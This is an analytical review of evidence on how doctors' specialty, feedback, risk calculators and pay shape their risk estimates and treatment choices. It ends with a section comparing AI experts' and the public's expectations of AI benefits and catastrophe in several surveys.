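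Both specialties did worse on watchful waiting, a question on which they agreed. Relias Media reports that only 10% to 20% of either group favoured it even for the mildest tumours, and almost nobody did for higher grades. In ProtecT, the men on active monitoring were about as likely to be alive after 15 years as the men assigned to treatment. The monitored men's cancer spread about twice as often, but 39% of them avoided both surgery and radiotherapy. The harm those treatments do to urinary and sexual function may last up to 12 years, according to Cancerworld.

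The principal investigator of the 1998 survey suggested that patients see both specialists to get a balanced view. However, consulting several experts doesn't correct an error that they share. A man who saw both specialists would have heard the arguments for surgery and for radiation, but probably nobody would have argued for waiting.

Doctors with less of a stake in either treatment may have been more open to watchful waiting. ecancer's *Prostate cancer treatment choices vary based on type of specialist consulted* describes a study of patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Men who saw primary care clinicians were more likely to receive watchful waiting, whatever their age and other illnesses.

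The specialists' dislike of waiting was more reasonable than the ProtecT results make it look. ProtecT doctors tested the monitored men's blood every three months in the first year, and most of these men eventually had treatment. So the trial compared immediate treatment with treatment when it seemed necessary. Watchful waiting can be much more passive. Hamdy and colleagues discuss a Scandinavian trial in which active treatment was consistently better than watchful waiting for men who already had symptoms.

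### Real patients and newer surveys

Specialists also disagree about real patients. *Two specialists, two recommendations* reports that the two doctors' recommendations agreed for only 33 of 108 men who each consulted both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Doctors could recommend more than one option. Surgery made up 79% of the urologists' recommendations, and radiation made up 68% of the radiation oncologists'. When the two disagreed, the urologist more often chose surgery and the radiation oncologist more often called both treatments equally appropriate, much as in 1998.

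*Specialty Biases Influence Recommended Treatment Strategies for Patients With High-Risk Prostate Cancer* (Kishan, Duchesne and colleagues, 2016) found that in nearly every scenario, specialists leaned towards treatments they could deliver, whether or not high-level evidence supported the recommendation.

Opinion about waiting has changed, though. Doctors now offer low-risk patients "active surveillance", testing them regularly and treating the cancer if it progresses. In 2014 specialists agreed that surveillance was effective, but most did not recommend it to their own suitable patients, according to Medical Xpress' *Most prostate cancer specialists don't recommend active surveillance for low-risk patients* (2014).

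Xu, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Specialty differences in treatment recommendations for low-risk prostate cancer*, surveyed 225 urologists and 95 radiation oncologists in Michigan and Georgia. Nearly all of them considered surveillance effective (96% of urologists and 89% of radiation oncologists), and the urologists were more likely to recommend it. This doesn't fit easily with the theory that specialists push the treatment they provide, because a urologist who recommends surveillance may give up an operation. But 99% of the urologists said they provided surveillance, so the result is consistent with the theory if surveillance counts as their treatment too. Only 36% of the invited doctors took part, and those enthusiastic about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

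Each extra year in practice lowered the odds that a doctor would recommend surveillance by about 3%, which compounds to roughly 46% over 20 years. The odds were also 36% lower in Georgia than in Detroit.

### Ten times as many tonsillectomies

Researchers have known for half a century that treatment depends on where a patient lives. *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) used records covering Vermont's whole population to compare neighbouring communities. John Wennberg, an epidemiologist, later applied this method, called small area analysis, elsewhere in New England.

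To compare areas, researchers first assign each town to the hospital its residents use most. They then count the operations each area's residents have, including those performed elsewhere, and divide by the number of residents. If they instead counted operations by hospital location, a town with a famous hospital would appear to have an unusually high rate of surgery because patients travel there from other areas.

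In Vermont, children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury, according to Kent Stater's *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*. The state's population was so uniform that differences in illness were unlikely to explain the gap.

Chance can make small places look different even when their doctors behave identically. Suppose two towns have 1,000 children each, and an average of 10 children in each town have the operation every year. In a given year, chance could easily make it 7 in one town and 13 in the other, nearly a twofold gap, but a tenfold gap is far too large to be due to chance.

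If neither illness nor luck explains the gap, doctors' opinions are an obvious possible explanation. Wennberg and Gittelsohn concluded that there was considerable uncertainty about how well different kinds and amounts of care worked. *Modus operandi* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1984) describes Wennberg's later view that the range of variation reflects how widely doctors disagree about the best way to diagnose and treat a condition.

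This is an argument by elimination, so anything the researchers failed to measure can be mistaken for a difference in doctors' opinions. The rates also don't show which town's rate was right. Surgeons in Morrisville may have removed many healthy tonsils, or children in Middlebury may have gone without an operation they needed. Wennberg had first looked for places with too little care, but the 1973 paper's conclusion treated too much care as an equally strong possibility.

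Doctors' choices for their own families suggest that their recommendations are sincere. Dartmouth Medicine quotes a finding that paediatricians' children had fewer tonsillectomies than other doctors' children in a sample of Californian physicians.

### Separating doctors' beliefs from patients' wishes

Medicare's average spending per patient, adjusted for local prices, ranged from under $7,000 in some regions to nearly $14,000 in others, according to NBER's *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014). In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), Cutler, Skinner and colleagues used survey answers from 598 cardiologists, 967 primary care doctors and 2,882 Medicare patients to test whether patients in high-spending regions simply want more treatment.

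The patients said, for instance, whether they would want a heart test that their doctor thought unnecessary (73% would) and whether they would want a respirator to live for another week or month. The doctors read vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients. Every doctor in a specialty judged the same cases, so differences in their answers could not come from some doctors having sicker patients.

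Two of the vignettes described patients, one aged 75 and the other 85, who had the most severe class of heart failure and were already taking the best available drugs. For such patients, guidelines recommended discussing palliative care, which aims at comfort, and advised against implanting a defibrillator. But 62% of cardiologists would recommend a defibrillator for the 75-year-old at least most of the time, and only 29% would discuss palliative care that often.

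Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they would usually recommend intensive treatment beyond the guidelines, and "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care. Cardiologists had to do so for both patients, while primary care doctors saw only the older one. About 24% were cowboys and 37% comforters. They used another vignette to measure how soon doctors would ask a stable patient to return for a check-up.

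The researchers could not link patients to their own doctors, so they averaged doctors' answers within each of 74 regions and compared the averages with Medicare spending there. The shares of cowboys and comforters accounted for 36% of the regional variation in spending during patients' last two years of life. Adding the frequency of check-ups raised this to 62%.

Patients' preferences alone accounted for 20%, but adding them to the doctors' answers raised the total only from 62% to 66%, so the doctors' answers already captured much of what patients' preferences could explain. This overlap may have arisen because doctors adapt to demanding patients, or because patients learn from their doctors what to want.

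Cutler and colleagues also estimated how much money was at stake. If there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all followed the guidelines on check-ups, spending at the end of life would fall by about 35% and total Medicare spending by up to 12%. They acknowledge that this calculation is conjectural. (The 62% is a share of the differences between regions, while the 35% is a share of the money.)

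Cowboys could still be right to intervene more if they were unusually skilled and got better results. Cutler and colleagues checked this with records of 560,392 heart attack patients. Regions with more cowboys spent more on these patients, but the patients were no more likely to survive a year. That makes it hard to defend the extra treatment as better judgment, although one-year survival doesn't capture every benefit.

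The evidence that doctors matter more than patients is less secure. The average region supplied only about 13 doctors and 20 patients, and the researchers suspect that they measured patients' preferences less accurately, which would make those preferences look less important. They also cite Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, who followed Medicare patients who moved between regions and attributed only about half of the difference in spending to doctors and hospitals, and the other half to patients.

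### Radiologists on guideline panels

Specialists also write many of the official guidelines that could limit the effect of individual doctors' preferences. Medical specialty societies produce most of the guidelines used in the United States, according to *Approval processes in evidence-based clinical practice guidelines sponsored by medical specialty societies*. These societies have a duty both to patients and to their members' professional interests.

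*Conflicting guidelines for screening mammography*, by Burda, Holmer and colleagues, examined 12 guidelines on whether women aged 40 to 49 at average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms. Radiologists, who interpret mammograms, had helped write five of the guidelines, and all five recommended routine screening. Only three of the seven written without a radiologist did.

The pattern is striking, but it comes from only 12 guidelines. The odds of recommending screening were about six times higher with a radiologist on the panel, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.14). The lead author's record was a clearer predictor. Each additional recent publication on breast disease multiplied the odds of a recommendation to screen by 2.32. Organisations that already favoured screening might also have been more inclined to invite radiologists and breast cancer researchers,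 so the panel's membership may not have caused its recommendation.

In a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Nejstgaard and Bero found no other study of whether guideline authors' specialty predicts their advice. They concluded that the influence of non-financial interests was uncertain.

Panels that rate the appropriateness of procedures provide more evidence. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies that compared individual panel members. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. People from groups subject to performance criteria were also more critical of those criteria than outsiders were. Apart from specialty, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that members' characteristics affected their judgments, and they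 preferred panels with several specialties.

Excluding everyone with a prior position from guideline panels would remove much of the expertise. In *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*, 71% of the clinical experts on panels had an intellectual conflict of interest, such as earlier publications on the subject. Only 14% of the methodologists, who are experts in weighing studies rather than treating the disease, had one.

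### Training, selection, patients and money

Urologists and radiation oncologists differ in their training, the kind of people who join their specialty, the patients they see and what they are paid for. Any of these differences could lead them to recommend different treatments.

Surgeons spend years learning from other surgeons, and that could shape their beliefs for life. In Xu and colleagues' survey, experienced specialists were less supportive of surveillance, which fits this explanation because many of them trained when few doctors recommended waiting. Another possible explanation is that they grew more attached to their treatments over decades of using them. But early training doesn't fix a doctor's habits completely. Cutler and colleagues cite research by Molitor showing that cardiologists who move to a region where treatment is more aggressive, or less aggressive, change their practice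 towards the local norm.

Molitor's result also suggests that selection doesn't fully explain regional differences, since the same cardiologist behaves differently after moving. The evidence against selection is weaker for specialties. People who like operating presumably still choose surgical careers, yet urologists almost never favoured watchful waiting in 1998 and recommended surveillance more readily than radiation oncologists in 2026. A stable selection effect can't explain that change, but it could still explain why the two specialties disagree at any one time.

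Differences between patients can't directly explain disagreement about the same written case, or about the 108 men who saw both specialists. But doctors' beliefs may come from their past patients. Urologists usually make the diagnosis, and *The effect of selection and referral biases* describes how the tumour, the patient's age and other illnesses partly determine who then sees a radiation oncologist. If urologists operate on the fitter men and refer the frailer ones, their surgical patients will live longer even if surgery is no better than radiation.

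Radiation oncologists see men whose cancer has returned after surgery, because radiotherapy is a standard next step. That ought to lower their opinion of surgery, yet most of them called it equivalent to radiation. Referral may also depend only weakly on patients' health. Prescrire describes a study in which a urologist's decision to refer depended more on the distance to a radiotherapy centre and the urologist's own views than on the patient's condition.

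Financial interest would also lead specialists to recommend what they provide. In the 1988 survey, specialists said they would choose the same treatment for themselves, which makes deliberate salesmanship unlikely, but a doctor can sincerely believe in a treatment partly because it pays well. In Cutler and colleagues' survey, only 9% of doctors admitted to sometimes intervening because of their practice's financial incentives. Doctors who worked alone or with one partner were more likely to be cowboys than those in larger groups or hospitals, which could reflect money or a lack of colleagues to challenge them.

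All the measured characteristics of doctors and their practices, including how insurers paid them, explained only about 6% of the variation in who was a cowboy. Cutler and colleagues attribute most of the rest to beliefs, but under their method an unmeasured financial motive would also count as a belief. They note that treatment rates also vary between regions within European countries, where doctors often have less to gain from each procedure, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Studies of changes in doctors' pay can measure the effect of money more directly.

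## What changes when doctors get feedback, risk scores or different pay

Urologists and radiation oncologists differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference affects their estimates. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing, such as what doctors know about their own results, and checking whether the doctors' estimates change. Few studies of medical judgment have done this, and even fewer have used a proper control group.

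### Telling surgeons how their patients did

Woodfield, Sagar and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of the Surgeons’ Clinical Prediction of Postoperative Major Complications*, collected predictions from 58 surgeons about 859 patients. The surgeons marked each patient's risk of a major complication on a 100-millimetre line immediately before and after surgery. They used a single line in the first phase and six lines, for different kinds of risk, in the second. Before the third phase, the researchers showed the surgeons in detail how accurate their predictions had been.

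Dilaver and colleagues list the C-statistics for each phase, along with those of POSSUM, a widely used surgical risk score.

| | One line | Six lines | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a major complication | 24.1% | 18.7% | 15.8% |
| Surgeons, before operating | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Surgeons, after operating | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| POSSUM | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The rise from 0.78 to 0.90 is large. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% ranges for the two figures (0.73 to 0.82 and 0.83 to 0.97) don't overlap.

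But Woodfield and colleagues had no control group. They compared the surgeons with their own earlier performance, and complications had become less common in the meantime. The POSSUM risk score, which the feedback did not affect, also ranked the later patients slightly better, so those patients may have been easier to rank. That might account for 0.03 of the surgeons' 0.12 improvement.

The improvement in the predictions surgeons made after operating is harder to credit to feedback, because most of it came in the second phase, before any surgeon had received feedback. Woodfield and colleagues concluded that the new form made no difference, so perhaps the surgeons were getting used to making predictions.

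The study also measured only how well surgeons ranked patients by risk. Six surgeons used the line as a logarithmic scale and two divided it into four categories, so a mark at 40 millimetres did not always mean a 40% risk. Feedback may also have corrected the surgeons' general optimism or pessimism, but the C-statistics don't measure that.

### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters get feedback on their predictions throughout their careers. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) described American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Their probabilities roughly matched how often the events occurred. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Daily Speculations, 2023) reposts the summary of a 1981 research review, which called weather forecasters "quite well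 calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years' experience of assessing probabilities.

Doctors did much worse with pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study) asked doctors at an outpatient clinic how likely their patients were to have it and found that their estimates were too high. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, apparently describing the same study, reports that when doctors were 88% confident of pneumonia, only 20% of the patients had it. That is a calibration ratio of 4.4 for the patients the doctors were surest about.

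Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors responded sensibly to how informative each symptom was and seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was. Even so, their estimates of its probability were badly wrong.

Feedback may explain why weather forecasters are better calibrated than doctors, but the two jobs also differ in other ways. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and the forecast has no effect on the rain. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may prescribe antibiotics, and when the patient recovers, the doctor can't tell whether the antibiotics cured pneumonia or the patient had a cold. Missing a case of pneumonia is also worse than failing to forecast rain, which gives doctors a reason to overestimate the risk. And one of the experiments in Murphy and Winkler (1973), *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, tested how forecasters'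 rain probabilities responded to "guidance" forecasts supplied to them, so the guidance may account for some of their good calibration.

In theory, feedback should improve forecasts even when the forecaster reasons perfectly. Suppose a doctor starts work in a new town and thinks it equally likely that 10% or 50% of patients with a bad cough there have pneumonia. If the patients otherwise look alike, the right forecast for the first one is 30%. A doctor who never learns any outcomes has no reason to change that forecast and will give it for all of the first hundred patients. The calibration ratio will then be about 3 if the true rate is 10%, or about 0.6 if it is 50%, even though the doctor reasoned correctly. A doctor who learns each outcome can correct the forecast quickly. If one of the first ten patients has pneumonia, the forecast for the eleventh should fall to about 11%.

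Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) proved the general result in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. People who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, if the order of the events makes no difference to them, they should expect good calibration only if they regard the events as independent. The doctor in the new town doesn't, because each case of pneumonia makes the higher rate more likely. Poor calibration without feedback is therefore not enough to show a bias. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected that the overconfidence found in earlier experiments was real.

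Practice at one task may not help much with another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, trained people to give better probabilities. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. The training worked, but it carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A surgeon who has learned from feedback to predict infections may need separate feedback to predict how well patients will walk.

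### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman, known for experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, and Gary Klein, known for studies of firefighters and others with sound intuitions, set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an intuitive judgment deserves trust only if the situation contains regular, valid clues to what will happen and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them.

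Kahneman and Klein argue that experts develop reliable intuition only when a situation has regular cues and they have enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses who care for newborn babies can meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular cases, they identified a set of signs, including a few that were the opposite of those in adults. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein thought the events were too complex for anyone to forecast, in which case more experience would not have helped.

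Doctors can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, and each success must have strengthened his trust in them. Conversely, the extra precautions that surgeons take with high-risk patients can make a correct forecast look wrong.

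The two conditions fit much of the evidence about surgeons. Surgeons are good at ranking patients by their risk of early death, and they usually hear about those deaths. They are poor at predicting long-term function, which they seldom see. The cochlear implant surgeons did not meet the first condition because they could not feel the clues that mattered.

However, the conditions explain how well doctors rank patients by risk better than they explain how accurately doctors estimate the level of risk. Surgeons who hear about every early death still overestimate the number of deaths, often by half or more. One reason may be that deaths are rare, so luck changes a surgeon's yearly count so much that telling a 3% risk from a 5% risk by personal experience could take many years.

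Kahneman and Klein also warn against using confidence as a guide, because a false intuition feels the same as a sound one. As an officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty remained. Such feedback may correct a forecaster's opinion of the method without making each new judgment feel any less convincing.

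Some researchers have found real expertise in doctors, and others have not. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. So a doctor's good record on one kind of judgment is a poor reason to trust the same doctor on another.

### Adding a formula to a surgeon's judgment

Some errors come from inconsistency and don't lean toward optimism or pessimism. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, who gave 29 clinicians the personality test results of 861 patients and asked which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, turned those weights into a formula, and used it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained only the clinician's own habits, so it was presumably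 more accurate because it applied them the same way every time.

A risk score is just as consistent, but it can't use anything outside its inputs. A surgeon might notice that a patient looks frail, or doubt the team in theatre that day. Combining the score with the surgeon's judgement should therefore work better than either alone. Yang and colleagues found five studies that had tried this, with the following C-statistics.

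| Patients and outcome | Surgeons alone | Score alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 with a torn aorta, death | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 537 leg amputations, death | 0.79 (consultants), 0.70 (trainees) | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 216 general surgery patients, complications | 0.72 (consultants), 0.56 (trainees) | 0.83 | 0.86 (consultants), 0.87 (trainees) |
| 1,013 general and vascular patients, complications | 0.64 before surgery, 0.65 after | 0.76 | 0.77 |
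| 25 written heart cases, major cardiovascular event | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The combination of the surgeons' estimates and the risk score ranked patients better than the score alone in all five studies. On average, its C-statistic was 0.04 higher than the score's and 0.07 higher than the surgeons'. But in the amputation study the consultants did slightly better on their own, and in the heart study, which had one surgeon, the combination only did as well as that surgeon.

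These gains are small, and some may not be real. In the aorta study, the 95% range for the combination (0.64 to 0.88) covers most of the range for surgeons alone (0.59 to 0.83). In the study of 1,013 patients, the researchers tested the combined model on the same patients they had used to fit it. This makes a model look better than it would on new patients, because it partly fits chance patterns in the original group. Even with that advantage, the combined model outperformed the score by only 0.01.

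The study of 216 patients has a different weakness, which is that the 0.83 and the 0.86 may describe different groups of people. *The value of surgeons intuition compared with a standardised risk calculator*, a trade press account, says that the researchers assessed the calculator on 9,182 patients, far more than the surgeons had judged. It also quotes one of the team, Dr Brat, as saying that including human intuition had not improved the model, a less favourable reading than Yang and colleagues gave.

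Of the five studies, only the amputation study has calibration ratios for all three methods: 1.81 for the consultants, 0.55 for the score and 0.85 for the two combined. The combination was closest to 1 because the consultants and the score erred in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancelled. A second source that was also too pessimistic would have helped much less.

It seems to matter who does the combining. In a study by El Moheb and colleagues, four surgeons predicted deaths from 150 written cases of emergency surgery, with and without seeing the prediction of a risk tool called POTTER. Seeing it improved the surgeons' ranking of patients, but POTTER alone still did better. On these cases the surgeons would have done best to copy the tool's answer. (Written cases suit a formula, because they leave out whatever a surgeon would notice at the bedside.)

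Relying on a tool may also weaken doctors' skills over time. Yang and colleagues mention a multicentre study in which AI assistance during colonoscopy led to poorer detection of precancerous growths, probably because the doctors lost some of their own skill. If risk scores have the same effect, surgeons' own estimates will slowly add less to the combination.

### A calculator that changed estimates but not decisions

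In the best experiment on risk scores, *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016), Sacks, Dawes and colleagues gave 779 American surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. About half of the surgeons, chosen at random, also saw a calculator's estimate of the risk of operating.

In a case of appendicitis, surgeons without the calculator put the risk of death or a serious complication at 24% on average, while those who saw the calculator's figure of 5% put it at 13%. In a case of blocked blood supply to the bowel, the averages were 65% without the calculator and 44% with it, and the calculator's figure was 25%. The calculator influenced the surgeons' estimates, but on average they were still well above its figures.

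Dilaver and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that a calculator makes surgeons' estimates more accurate and less varied. But the researchers judged accuracy by how close the estimates were to the calculator's, and did not check them against what happened to real patients. Seeing almost any number might have moved the surgeons' estimates somewhat. Kahneman and Klein describe experiments on this effect, called anchoring, in which people first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 then estimate a much higher price than people first asked about $30,000. The trial could have separated learning from anchoring by showing some surgeons a deliberately wrong figure.

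The calculator did not change how likely the surgeons were to recommend an operation. Both groups averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale. This is puzzling because *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), a companion paper, found that differences in how surgeons saw the risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions on four such cases.

The calculator estimates only the danger of operating, but perhaps surgeons needed an estimate of the danger of not operating. In the companion paper, surgeons were more likely to operate when they thought it dangerous not to, and this association was stronger than the one with the expected benefit of surgery (32.7 points against 18.7). A surgeon who thinks an inflamed appendix must come out will think so whether the risk of surgery is 24% or 13%.

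Or the surgeons may have decided first and chosen risk estimates to match. That would produce the correlation in the companion paper and explain why changing the estimates didn't change the decisions. The doctors who rated warfarin highly and prescribed it often may likewise have chosen their ratings to match their prescribing. In either case, correcting a doctor's estimate of risk doesn't guarantee different treatment.

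### Paying doctors by the procedure

Researchers can test the effect of money by studying fee changes unrelated to patients' needs. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) uses such a change in Medicare, which pays doctors a fee for each service, adjusted for local costs. In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 payment areas into 89, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others, depending on which neighbours an area had joined.

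Where fees rose by 2%, doctors provided about 3% more care on average. The effect was much larger for elective procedures such as cataract surgery than for treatment that left doctors less choice. Clemens and Gottlieb found little effect on patients' health, though those estimates were imprecise.

In *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service*, Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin (1987) randomly assigned paediatric residents at one clinic to be paid by the visit or by a fixed salary. Those paid by the visit scheduled roughly 30% more visits per child, and the extra visits were largely check-ups for healthy children. They provided more check-ups than guidelines recommended, but they also missed fewer of the recommended ones than the salaried residents did. The trial was small, and an extra check-up is much less serious than an operation.

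So payment changes what doctors do, at least when the right amount of care is a matter of opinion, but it doesn't necessarily change what they believe. A surgeon may know that some patients with slightly cloudy vision will gain a little from cataract surgery, but treat them only when a higher fee makes it worthwhile to staff an extra operating session. The surgeon's estimate of the benefit could be the same, and accurate, before and after the fee rises.

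Money might still affect beliefs more slowly, if doctors come to think more highly of treatments they provide more often. Neither study measured doctors' estimates of benefits or risks before and after their pay changed, so neither can show whether this happens. The results are good evidence that a fee can influence what doctors recommend, but only weak evidence that it can distort their forecasts.

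### Which causes have experiments behind them

Inconsistency is among the possible causes of error with the most direct support. Goldberg removed it by replacing clinicians with formulas that used the clinicians' own weights, and accuracy improved. But inconsistency scatters judgments, so it can't explain why surgeons as a group predict too many deaths or too few leaks.

The randomised evidence that doctors misjudge risk because they lack information is weaker. Surgeons who saw a risk calculator's figure moved their estimates towards it, but an accurate figure would improve an estimate even if wishful thinking had distorted it. The trial supports calculators as a remedy but doesn't show why the surgeons' estimates were too high. The narrower claim that doctors err because they don't see outcomes depends on Woodfield and colleagues' uncontrolled study and the comparison with weather forecasters.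 That claim is probably right for some outcomes, since feedback should help even a perfect reasoner, but nobody has tested it by giving feedback to a random half of a group of surgeons.

Experiments support an effect of money on doctors' behaviour, but not on their risk estimates. Attachment and selection have even less experimental support. Both are plausible, but the evidence for them consists of patterns that other causes could also produce.

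## What people inside and outside AI companies say about the risk

The medical studies suggest several ways people might misjudge their own work. Before applying any of them to AI developers, we need to know whether insiders are more optimistic about AI than other people. People close to the technology clearly expect more benefit from it than the public does. There is less evidence on how the two groups' expectations of catastrophe compare, and it is mixed.

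### A gap over benefits

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and a separate survey of about 1,000 AI experts. According to a news summary, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. In an interview with Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam discussed the finding that 56% of the public but only 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses.

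*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found a similar gap. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London surveyed people who had posted research papers on AI, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. In the same comparison, 36% of the public thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

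Researchers and the public agreed much more about harm. When they picked possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

In medicine, the outsiders were the patients, who tended to expect more from treatment than clinicians did. But a patient who has agreed to an operation wants it to work, while most people never chose to have AI. Wiblin remarked to Yam that someone who dislikes smartphones can do without one but can't opt out of losing a job to AI. Experts may also expect to gain more from AI than other people do, in which case both groups could be right about their own prospects.

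### Five per cent

People can expect large benefits from AI and still think a catastrophe is likely. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to estimate the probability of one. With the research group AI Impacts, they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people answered in October 2023.

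In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave very high numbers. News reports can therefore give quite different impressions of the result depending on which figure they use.

Each respondent saw one of three versions of this question, chosen at random. Everyone also answered a broader question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the results for each wording.

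| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the third event can't be more probable than the first, yet respondents gave it a higher probability. Different people answered the two questions, but they were randomly assigned and the samples were large, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Naming a mechanism apparently made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

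For the last question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which should if anything raise the probability of disaster. But the mean was only 9%, perhaps because they also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Wording alone can therefore change the average by a factor of two. If two groups answer different questions, a difference that large between their averages doesn't show that they disagree.

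The median answer for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in AI Impacts' earlier surveys, in 2016 and 2022. This stability is a little suspicious. In 2022, researchers as a group gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. In 2023 that date moved up to 2047, and one might expect their estimates of the danger to change too. Perhaps they think the danger doesn't depend on the date, or perhaps 5% is what people write when they think something is unlikely but can't dismiss it.

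Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme effect of wording from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Graduates who first saw the odds of other rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. The UK GPs who overestimated small treatment benefits may have had the same difficulty with small probabilities.

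Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that this explains the 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, she argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Nearly half the respondents also gave at least 10%, which is hard to explain as a misreported tiny number. This is a good reply if respondents had a tiny probability in mind and wrote it down badly, but it is weaker if they had no definite probability in mind. The GPs' answers suggest that people who are guessing write numbers such as 10 or 20 when the truth is much smaller.

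These answers are also three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace described the results as "coming soon" in the *FAQ*.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for such probabilities. They argue that doing so treats the researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are.

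Some of the researchers whom AI Impacts had invited made related complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He pointed out that some of them told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. (The three extinction questions illustrate the difficulty, since the answers rose when the question did name a mechanism.)

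The UCL team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 4.0% named the related problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control.

Both surveys could be right about how worried researchers are, because the UCL team's 3.4% is a share of people, while AI Impacts' 5% is a probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, just as someone facing an operation might worry most about the pain without thinking that the risk of death is zero.

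The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities to the UCL respondents. Of eleven scenarios, AI spreading false information worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set correctly ranked seventh by the number of respondents who were extremely concerned.

Grace wrote the AI Impacts *FAQ* to clear up misunderstandings about her surveys, and in it she defends asking researchers to guess about such an uncertain future. She argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future, so the guesses of well-informed people are better than unstated ones. She also says that people often assume nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, and that the survey shows this is false. Neither argument requires the 5% to be accurate, and Grace doesn't claim it is.

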